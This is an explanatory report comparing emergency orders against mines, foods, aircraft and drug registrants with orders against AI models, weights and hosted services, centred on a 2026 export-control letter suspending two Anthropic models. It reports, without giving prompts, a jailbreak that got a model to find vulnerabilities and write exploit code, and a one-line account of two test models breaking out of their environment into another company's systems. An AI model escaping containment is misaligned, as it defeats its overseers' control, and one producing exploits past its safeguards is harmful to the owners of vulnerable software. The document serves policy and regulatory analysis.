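# What an AI emergency order would act on, compared with orders against products and facilities

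## What is an emergency order, and which parts of an AI system could it name?

An emergency order is a binding government command that takes effect before the person or company it binds has had a full hearing. Governments use them when waiting would be dangerous. For example, a mine inspector can close a tunnel, an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, and a safety agency can pull a product from sale.

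It is less obvious what an order would act on when it concerns artificial intelligence. A grounded aircraft is one object that officials can find. An AI model is a file of numbers. One company produces it on a large bank of computers, the same company or another then runs it for users, and other companies build it into their own products. An order could name the computation that makes the file, the file itself, the service that runs it, the computers, or a business that depends on it. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on two of the Claude models trained by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

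### The four parts of an order

Any emergency order has a target, an addressee, a command and a reach. The target is the thing or activity the order acts on, and the addressee is the person or company that must obey. The command may be to stop an activity, withdraw people or goods, recall goods already distributed, preserve something, or destroy it. The reach is how far the duty extends across territory, to any successor who takes over the addressee's business, and to third parties such as contractors and customers.

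American mining law gives a simple example of the split. Under section 817 of *Title 30* of the U.S. Code, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must work out how much of the mine it affects, then order the operator to get people out of that area and keep them out. Christopher Cain, an inspector with the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), used this power on 22 May 2012 at the Low Splint A coal mine. According to his testimony in the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Mill Branch Coal Corporation v. Secretary of Labor* (2012), pressure was pushing up the floor of one section, the Southeast Mains. The floor had forced a conveyor belt into the roof, and Cain had to crawl through parts of an escape route. The company had already stopped digging coal there and was removing its machinery, but seven miners were still working in the area.

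The target of Cain's order was the Southeast Mains area, and the addressee was the operator, Mill Branch Coal Corporation. The command was to withdraw people and bar entry, which stopped the company from recovering the machinery it still owned. The order's reach ended at the edge of the area, and drawing that edge took judgement. Cain's supervisor had told him to hold off until they had looked at the area as a whole, and later defended the wide boundary by saying that nobody could tell how far back a failure would spread.

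Officials on duty, miners' representatives and their consultants are among those who may still enter a closed area under the U.S. Code's *30 USC 814*. According to MSHA's policy manual, "operator" also covers independent contractors, so an order can be addressed to a contractor too. Section 817 has no clause on a sale of the mine and hardly needs one, because the area doesn't move and the order lasts until an official, the Commission or a court lifts it.

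Mill Branch contested the order on 24 May, the hearing opened on 5 June, and the judge upheld the order in a decision dated 7 August, eleven weeks after Cain gave it. The statute forbids the Commission and the courts to grant temporary relief from such an order in the meantime. The judge had to decide only whether Cain had abused his discretion, given what he could know when he gave the order, and not whether he had been right about the rock.

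At Low Splint A, the company that had to obey the order also ran the site. But an order can target one party's product and be addressed to someone else. In October 2026 the US Homeland Security Department ordered civilian federal agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their computer systems, along with third-party services that use its model, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The order was addressed to the agencies, so DeepSeek received no command, and its model kept running for everyone else.

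Commands can also be combined, which matters a good deal for AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut the system down. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) and its operating records. A shutdown under the bill would therefore keep evidence for investigators and leave the company able to switch the model back on, whereas an order to destroy the weights would do neither.

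Like the mine statute, the bill would require a company to obey an order while contesting it. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the petition would not suspend the order and would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Anadolu Agency noted in July 2026 that the company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives the department no direct access to developers' servers.

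### From chips to users

Building a chatbot or a coding tool starts with a compute cluster, a large group of linked AI chips in one or more data centres. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, says that pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training a general-purpose model, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can do it.

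Some developers rent their chips, so the company that owns the cluster may not be the company that trains the model. The two can also be in different countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against remote use of advanced chips, because American sellers needed a licence to ship them to China but Chinese companies could still use them over the internet in data centres elsewhere (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). An order that names a cluster could therefore be addressed to at least two parties, the owner of the machines and the tenant who decides what runs on them.

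The developer carries out a training run on the cluster. A model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. During the run, the model processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault does not erase weeks of work. A checkpoint from late in the run is already a working model, so stopping the run does not get rid of the model.

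Pre-training produces a base model. In post-training, the developer refines that model on selected data, or rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones, and alternates this with tests until the results are satisfactory. Many developers continue training a model after release to keep it up to date. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. "The training run" can therefore mean any of several computations, sometimes run by different companies, so an official drafting an order has to specify which.

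Training produces a file of weights, which does nothing in storage. To use it, the developer or a cloud company loads it onto servers, which compute answers to users' questions from the weights. Engineers call this inference. The same kinds of chips carry out training and inference, so a cluster can matter for both. A popular model runs on many groups of servers at once, each with its own copy of the weights, so even a model under one company's tight control exists in many copies.

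The effect of an emergency order would depend on whether it named a model or the product built around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Users can reach a model through an app or through an API endpoint, a network address where other software sends requests. An order that named the app would not affect businesses that call the same model through the API, and the app would keep working on its other models if an order named only one of them.

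Developers also use their models internally, sometimes before any outsider can. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anadolu reported that one of them was still in internal testing. An order to close a public service would not have affected that model.

Deployers are businesses and public bodies that use a model, or build a product on one, without having trained it. A typical deployer is a shop whose customer-service chatbot sends each question to another company's model. The shop's customers may never learn whose model answers them.

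The five possible targets sit along this chain as follows.

| Possible target | Place in the chain | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster | The chips that carry out training and inference | The owner of the machines, often a cloud company; a tenant decides what runs on rented chips |
| Training run | The computation that produces or changes the weights | The developer, on its own or rented chips |
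| Model weights | The file that training leaves behind, checkpoints included | The developer while the file stays private; after release, anyone with a copy |
| Hosted service | The servers, app and API endpoint through which users reach the model | The developer, or a cloud company that runs the model |
| Deployer's business | The products that other companies build on the model | The deployer, who either relies on a hosted service or runs a copy of the weights |

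Two questions apply to every row. The first is how the choice of target affects enforcement, including who has to act and how an official could tell that they had. At Low Splint A, an inspector could go back underground and look for people. Nobody can see from outside a data centre whether its servers have stopped running a particular file, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have officials check a shutdown through audits, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The second question is whether the order reaches copies of the model. This didn't arise at the mine, which exists in only one place. For an AI model, the answer depends mainly on how the developer released the weights.

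### Hosted and open-weight models

The weights of a hosted model stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Because every request passes through machines the host controls, the host can block one account, change how the model behaves for everybody, or switch it off. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, and the altered version normally stays on the host's servers too. An order to the host can therefore cut off many users and fine-tuned versions at once.

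Hosting a model does not fully prevent others from copying or imitating it. Someone could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Someone could also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Because distillation needs only the answers, a company with ordinary access to a hosted model could imitate it without holding its weights.

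An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download. (Many people call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data.) Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers or a rented cloud account, alter it and pass it on. They can also strip out its safeguards far more easily than a user of a hosted model could. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the file down, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues conclude that releasing weights is irreversible. They also put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so the problem is not limited to weak models.

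A model can be open-weight and hosted at the same time. Its developer may run an app and an API while other companies download the weights and run their own services, so an order that closed only the developer's service would leave the others running. The October order on DeepSeek covered third-party services that use the model as well as DeepSeek's own products.

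## What do existing emergency orders act on, and why can they be enforced?

Existing emergency orders act against a thing, a person, or both. The difference is clearest in product-safety law, where one section lets the government choose any of the three.

### Suing the product or its seller

The Consumer Product Safety Commission polices the safety of household goods in the United States. Section 12 of its statute (15 U.S.C. § 2061) covers any consumer product that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The Commission can sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer in federal court, sue the product itself, or do both.

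A suit against a product, called an action in rem (Latin for "against a thing"), follows the procedure of admiralty courts, which can seize a ship in port and decide a claim against it whether or not the owner appears. The Commission can bring one in any federal district where it finds the product, and the court can then seize and condemn the goods. This works even if the maker is abroad or insolvent, but it covers only the goods that officials have found. Such a suit would work better against a warehouse full of faulty heaters than against the same heaters spread over ten thousand living rooms.

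To deal with heaters already in people's living rooms, the Commission needs someone who can be ordered to act. Under section 12, a court can order a company to warn the public, notify the purchasers it knows of, and recall, repair or replace the product or refund its price, even though the company no longer holds the goods. The Commission can sue in any district where the company does business, so it doesn't need a separate case for every place where the product ended up.

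Section 12 is slower than the mine inspector's power because the Commission cannot issue the order itself and has to persuade a judge, who may grant temporary relief before deciding the case. Section 15 of the same Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), lets the Commission order notice of the hazard more quickly. Once it has filed a section 12 suit and notified the manufacturer, it can do so without the hearing it normally has to offer first.

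The law on toxic chemicals also lets the Environmental Protection Agency act against either the chemical or a person, but it covers more kinds of people. Under *15 USC 2606*, the agency can sue anyone who makes, processes, distributes, uses or disposes of an imminently hazardous chemical. A factory that bought the chemical for its own use could therefore be a defendant, whereas section 12 extends only as far as the shop that sold the heater.

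The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) directs emergency food orders at a company it calls the responsible party. Under section 350l of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the FDA must first give that company a chance to stop distributing a dangerous food and recall it voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop immediately and to tell everyone who makes, transports, stores or sells the food to stop too. The FDA can limit the halt to certain areas or markets if that would not endanger the public. The company can have an informal hearing within two days. The FDA can order a recall, with a timetable and regular progress reports, only after offering that hearing. The emergency order is therefore the earlier order to stop distribution and notify others.

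The FDA went through every step in 2018 with Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company that sold powdered kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. Two samples from a shop in Tigard, Oregon, had tested positive for salmonella, as had four more that the FDA collected. The FDA says that on 30 March it invited the company to recall the products, and on 31 March it ordered the company to stop distributing them. The company did not use its opportunity for a hearing. The FDA then issued the recall order on 2 April, according to CIFOR's *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018), a notice for state regulators. It was the first time the agency had ordered a food recall because a company refused to do one itself.

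The Triangle order covered every food containing powdered kratom that the company had made, processed, packed or held. The FDA could name only three of these products, all sold under the brand Raw Form Organics, and believed there might be others. Because the order defined its target by company instead of by brand, it also covered products the FDA had not yet identified. But finding those products still depended on the company, which had denied investigators access to its records and whose employees would not discuss the findings.

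### Closing a mine or a food plant

The withdrawal order at Low Splint A closed one section of a coal mine. Section 817 of Title 30 of the U.S. Code requires every such order to be written and signed, to describe the danger in detail, and to describe the closed area. The area can be large or small. In one case before FMSHRC, the commission that also decided the Mill Branch dispute, an inspector issued an imminent danger order mainly because of methane across an area six tunnels wide and 25 connecting passages deep. The U.S. Department of Labor reported that the danger at 3M's granite mine near Little Rock, Arkansas, in August 2024 was one miner working 13 feet above the ground without fall protection.

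The Little Rock inspection also produced an order that applied to people. Inspectors found two untrained miners and ordered them withdrawn until they had completed their training. The mine could stay open, but the operator had to keep the two miners away, whereas an imminent danger order requires it to keep nearly everyone out of a particular area.

A withdrawal order can last only hours, as one did in a case decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (1974). The court concluded that the company still had grounds for complaint after officials ended the order. MSHA publishes a list of the imminent danger orders its inspectors have issued since July 2010, except those that it or a court later vacated.

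The FDA can stop a plant from selling food without closing the building. Food facilities must register with the agency, and section 350d(b) of Title 21 allows it to suspend a registration. It first did so on 26 November 2012, when it suspended the registration of Sunland, a peanut butter maker in Portales, New Mexico, whose products it suspected of carrying salmonella. Sunland could not introduce food from the plant into commerce, within the state or beyond it, until the agency restored the registration (Carvajal and Fleder, *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a Food Facility’s Registration*, 2012). The suspension took effect as soon as the company's president received the letter (Occupational Health & Safety, *FDA Suspends Sunland Inc.'s Food Facility Registration*, 2012).

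Until Congress created this power in 2011, the FDA needed a court order to stop a company from selling contaminated food, and Food Safety Magazine noted that going to court often used up critical time. The FDA described the Sunland suspension as the first time it could in effect use its own authority to keep a company from distributing harmful food. Sunland then agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, which required it to correct the problems inspectors had found before selling nut butter again.

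Suspending the registration addressed the plant's future output but not the jars Sunland had already shipped. The government also needed a recall for those, and an extensive one was already under way when the letter arrived. The same problem arises with a model whose developer has already released the weights.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board. On 13 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX with immediate effect. The order, published as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), prohibited American airlines and other operators with an FAA certificate from flying the aircraft, and prohibited anyone from flying it in US territory.

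The FAA aimed its grounding order at operators because they decide whether an aircraft takes off. The order applied to Boeing only when it flew the aircraft itself. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, such as those to move an aircraft to storage or repair, or to test a newly built one. It could also certify aircraft as experimental so that Boeing could try out design changes. These exceptions allowed the work needed to end the grounding.

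The FAA could fine a small business or an individual up to $13,333 per flight. It could fine a pilot up to $1,466 per flight or take away the pilot's licence. An airline could lose its operating certificate, which would hurt a large carrier far more than fines of that size. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) counted 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft worldwide on 11 March, with 59 operators. Of these, 74 were on the US register. The order covered the other 313 only if they entered US territory or an American operator flew them, so it did not apply to a MAX flying between two Asian cities for an Asian airline.

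Other governments had to ground those aircraft, and many did so before the United States. EASA's *AD 2019-0051R1* (2019), a directive from the European Union's aviation safety agency, records that Europe suspended flights from 19:00 UTC on 12 March. Canada also acted before the FAA, and Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that regulators or airlines in dozens of countries had grounded their fleets. The worldwide grounding therefore consisted of many national orders, which worked because each regulator had power over the aircraft in its own territory.

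The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, twenty months after issuing it, according to its *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020). For existing US-registered aircraft, the lifting took effect when the agency published a new directive. This directive required corrective action on each aircraft before it flew again, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Operators also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance. Because the agency knew which aircraft it had grounded, it could make each one meet the new conditions before returning to service.

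### Suspending a licence

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the companies, pharmacies and clinicians that handle controlled drugs such as opioids. Section 824 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code normally requires the government to give a registrant at least 30 days' notice before a hearing on suspension, and a chance to propose a plan to correct the problem. If there is imminent danger, the government can suspend the registration before taking these steps. The suspension lasts through the proceeding and any court review, unless the government withdraws it or a court ends it.

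On 10 February 2026 the DEA suspended Richie Pharmacal, a drug distributor in Glasgow, Kentucky, after finding compliance discrepancies and violations at its distribution facility (DEA, 2026). The company could no longer handle any controlled substances. It had 30 days to ask for a hearing, but asking would not lift the suspension. On 6 April the DEA did the same to A+ Pharmacy, a retail pharmacy in Chattanooga, Tennessee, after a joint investigation with the state's pharmacy board. An order can also target one person's registration. In *Dawn Evert, N.P.; Decision and Order* (2025), the DEA had suspended a single numbered registration belonging to a nurse practitioner in Colorado.

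A DEA emergency order responds to danger from the conduct of the registrant it names, and other registrants can still lawfully sell the same drugs. The DEA's *Administrative Actions* defines imminent danger by the registrant's failure to keep effective controls against diversion or to meet its other duties. A mine inspector, by contrast, can close an area without deciding that the operator did anything wrong.

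Section 824 also lets officials seal the drugs in the registrant's possession, so that the stock cannot pass to somebody else while the registrant is barred from trading. Nobody may dispose of sealed drugs until all appeals are over, except that a court can order the sale of perishable stock and hold the money. If the suspension ends in a final revocation, the drugs become government property. The government can also limit a suspension to one particular drug. If a registrant has gone out of business, officials may seize or seal the remaining drugs and hold them for the owner or for whoever takes over the business.

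Courts can loosen a DEA suspension in the meantime, but they cannot loosen a mine withdrawal order. Reisman (2026), in *Judge Trims DEA's Suspension Of Fla. Pharmacy's Permits*, reported that a federal judge in Washington partly suspended a DEA order against a Florida pharmacy after finding that the agency had not adequately explained its action.

In the table, the section 12 entry describes what the statute allows, and each of the other entries describes what an agency did in a particular case.

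| Order | Target | Addressee | Command | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product suit, section 12 | The hazardous product | The maker, distributor or retailer; nobody, if the suit is against the product alone | Give notice, recall, repair, replace or refund; or seizure by the court | Goods that officials find; buyers the company knows, and others through public notice |
| Food recall, Triangle, 2018 | All food with powdered kratom that the company made, processed, packed or held | Triangle | Stop distribution, notify the supply chain, then recall | Every business in the supply chain; consumers through public advice |
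| Mine withdrawal, Low Splint A, 2012 | One section of the mine | Mill Branch Coal Corporation | Remove people and keep them out | The edge of the area |
| Food plant suspension, Sunland, 2012 | The plant's registration | Sunland | Put no food from the plant on the market | Future sales from that plant, in any state |
| Grounding, Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Every aircraft of two models | US-certificated operators, and anyone flying one in the United States | Do not take off | US operators; everyone in US territory |
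| Drug registration, Richie Pharmacal, 2026 | The company's authority to handle controlled drugs | Richie Pharmacal | Handle no controlled drugs | One registrant, and its stock if officials seal it |

### What makes the orders enforceable

An order is easiest to enforce when its target stays in a known place, officials can count it, and its holder has a licence or registration to lose. It also helps if only a few people hold the target, nobody can copy it, and its use is visible from outside. None of the orders above fully has all six advantages, and some work well with only two or three.

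Inspectors can visit a mine, a peanut butter plant or a pharmacy because it stays in one place. Aircraft move, but they have to land at airports, and a grounding order keeps them there. Powdered kratom was in a known place only while it was on Triangle's premises or a shop's shelf.

Officials can tell when they have finished enforcing an order if they can count what it covers. The FAA could work through a list of 74 aircraft, and the DEA can suspend one certificate and then has nothing else to locate. Without Triangle's records, nobody outside the company could tell how many brands the recall covered, so nobody could have confirmed that it was complete.

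Registration gives the regulator a list of names and a way to penalise a company without having to find its goods. With its registration suspended, Sunland's plant could have gone on making peanut butter, but every sale would have been unlawful. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can't do this to a heater company, which needs no licence to sell heaters, so it has to sue. Regulators of driverless cars, by contrast, can suspend the permits that operators need. Licensing also draws other businesses into enforcement. When the DEA suspended Richie Pharmacal, it reminded distributors of their duty to watch for suspicious orders from customers, so a pharmacy that breaks the rules may be caught by its suppliers as well as the government.

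The number of holders matters more when an order covers a type of thing than when it names a single person. The FAA could ground a whole model of aircraft partly because 59 operators held all of them, and each already dealt with an aviation authority. The DEA doesn't need the holders to be few, because it acts against one registrant at a time. If the drug itself were the danger, the DEA would have to reach every pharmacy that stocked it.

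The grounding also covered newly built aircraft, because the FAA's order named two models and no serial numbers. An AI order could likewise be written to cover every copy of a named model, but it would be harder to enforce. The FAA could find each new MAX because building an airliner takes a large factory, and nobody could have produced one without the agency hearing of it. Someone can copy a file of model weights onto a storage drive without leaving any trace that an official could see from outside.

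Flights are very easy to observe. When President Trump announced the grounding, a public flight-tracking map showed around three dozen of the aircraft in the air, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Anyone with a web browser could have spotted a violation the next day. Drug sales are much harder to see, so the DEA relies on records of stock and orders. This works as long as the company keeps honest records and lets officials read them. Triangle did not let officials read its records, so the FDA had to work from samples.

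Orders against the mine and the aircraft can be enforced largely because of their location and visibility. For the pharmacy and the distributor, the licence and the records serve most of that purpose. An order against a hosted model would similarly need the host's logs and a penalty heavy enough to make the host keep them accurately.

### Products already sold

Recalls are weakest once the product has reached the consumer. The Triangle order bound the company and, through the notices it had to send, the businesses that handled its products. It placed no duty on the people who had bought the powder, though the FDA advised them to throw it away. The FDA also advised them to discard any kratom no longer in its original packaging and to wash the containers, because loose powder in a jar has no label showing who made it.

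The statutes rely on publicity for this last step. A court acting under section 12 can make a company notify the purchasers it knows of, but a shop that sold a heater for cash may not know who bought it. Food law requires notice to consumers to whom the food "was, or may have been" distributed, along with a press release that names the food and describes the risk. The FDA must also put a photograph of the food on its website if it has one, and consider publishing a list of the shops that received the most dangerous products. These measures help consumers recognise the product but do not oblige them to do anything.

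Officials also find it hard to tell how well a recall has worked. The FDA can demand progress reports from the company, but these show only how much of the product has come back, not what happened to the rest. An unreturned jar of peanut butter may still be in a cupboard, or its owner may have eaten it or thrown it out. An unreturned heater is more likely to still be in use, because heaters last for years.

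The 737 MAX shows that a regulator can still act on a product after it has been sold. Airlines were already flying the aircraft when the FAA acted, and the agency gave its order directly to them instead of asking Boeing to get the planes back. It could do this because it knew who the operators were and could take away their certificates. A heater recall has to go through the seller because no authority has a list of the owners. The chemicals law allows the government to sue users, but the government has to find them first.

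A developer that has published a model's weights is closer to Triangle's position than to Boeing's. Some of those who downloaded the file may be large companies with known addresses, and an order could bind them directly if they were within the government's territory. The others are as hard to reach as the kratom buyers, and unlike kratom, the file does not get used up.

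## What would an order against a hosted model stop?

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter restricted only foreigners, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic had disabled both models for all users worldwide by midnight.

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

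### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private letter that immediately requires one company to get an export licence. The public can't comment first, as it usually can on a new regulation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

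Bloomberg saw a copy of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted its account. Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The requirement would last until the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and the company could apply for licences through the bureau's online portal.

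In export law, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The term therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff. A German engineer in San Francisco who had a green card could have kept working with the models, but one on a temporary work visa could not.

Lutnick cited a rule about the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use American technology, but he did not explain the danger. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

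Reports differ on how long Anthropic had to comply. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* gives the time as less than 90 minutes. Anthropic wrote only that the order took effect immediately, and Bloomberg's account of the letter mentions no deadline, so the 90-minute figure may have come from a conversation with officials.

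The claim that Anthropic had no warning is also disputed. Fortune, citing Politico, described several calls before the letter in which Amodei argued to senior officials that the bypass was narrow. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

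Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can tell which account sent a request and roughly where it came from, but neither shows whether the user is a citizen. Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working. The company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

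### Easing and lifting the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and dropped the licence requirement for some of those he had shut out. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of listed organisations at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

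Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could approve its users by name. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safety depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got around.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The order had covered two models, but the protocols would also cover models that Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

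In the meantime, four House members from both parties had written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement and whether other companies should expect similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that no such review had been needed (S&P Global, 2026).

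### Did the letter act on the model, on access or on answers?

Export law was written for things that move between countries. Under the Export Administration Regulations, sending goods, software or "technology" out of the United States is an export. "Technology" roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

The regulations also recognise a "deemed export", in which nothing leaves the country. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a chip company in Texas that gives controlled design documents to a visiting Indian engineer has, in law, exported them to India.

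A foreign employee of Anthropic who can open the model weights file is in much the same position as the engineer. A customer is in a different position, because a hosted model's weights stay on the server and the customer receives only answers, not the weights or source code.

This is why answering a request over an API may not be an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use remotely. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS's position in these opinions was that remote use is not an export unless the provider transfers technology or source code. All three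 opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

Lawyers have read the June letter in three ways, and each would have stopped something different.

The law is clearest if the order targeted the weights, but then the order would have stopped very little. Anthropic would have had to keep the weights from its foreign staff and could have continued serving everyone else. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case of the department treating a model itself as controlled technology, and a January 2025 rule that listed weights as an export item was no longer being enforced.

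Anthropic understood the order to restrict access, which would cover every chat and API request from a foreign person. The text does not clearly support this reading. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict API or chatbot access at all. But Lutnick's second letter strongly suggests that he meant access, because it allowed trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model".

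The third possible target is the model's answers. Rozenshtein pointed out that an answer explaining how to build or run a controlled hacking tool might be "technology". This would avoid the argument over whether users receive the model, since they plainly receive its answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay objected that the letter mentioned no particular answers and no controlled products those answers would help make. An order aimed at hacking instructions would also have left Anthropic free to answer foreigners' questions on unrelated subjects, such as French grammar.

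### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters of the order can argue that the danger of a model like Mythos 5 comes from access to it. A foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in American software does not need the weights if it can send the code to the API and read the reply. If export control is meant to keep certain capabilities from adversaries, guarding the weights while leaving the service open would defeat its purpose. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless set out the legal version of this argument, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software as well as goods.

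The statute that Lutnick cited also allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which implies that the department will sometimes act before it has written detailed rules. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. If Fable 5's safeguards did not work, officials could not rely on Anthropic to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, and a ban on all foreign access would be crude but defensible.

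Supporters can also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a hosted model's answers and so gains some of the technology through access. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay replied with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. The comparison helps only with foreign persons inside the United States, because sending the program abroad is an export anyway. For users abroad, the better reply is that only the model's answers cross the border.

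Opponents first object to the order's breadth. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Everyone in Canada and Britain lost access because of a risk that the rule ties to other governments.

The department's past position also supports them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The Harvard Law Review essay added that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. That is in some tension with the first argument, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated the model to customers who never receive it.

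The evidence for the danger is also thin. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. These are the company's own tests, and they cover only the behaviour in Amazon's report. They do not rule out another jailbreak that could unlock the stronger abilities underneath Fable 5. But if the results are right, the order removed an ability that foreigners could get from other public models, as Anthropic had already said in its statement that same evening.

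For ordinary customers, the legal case against reading the old rules to cover remote access is stronger than the case for it. The government's worry about access is reasonable, but it supports passing the Remote Access Security Act more than it supports treating the old rules as if Congress had already passed it.

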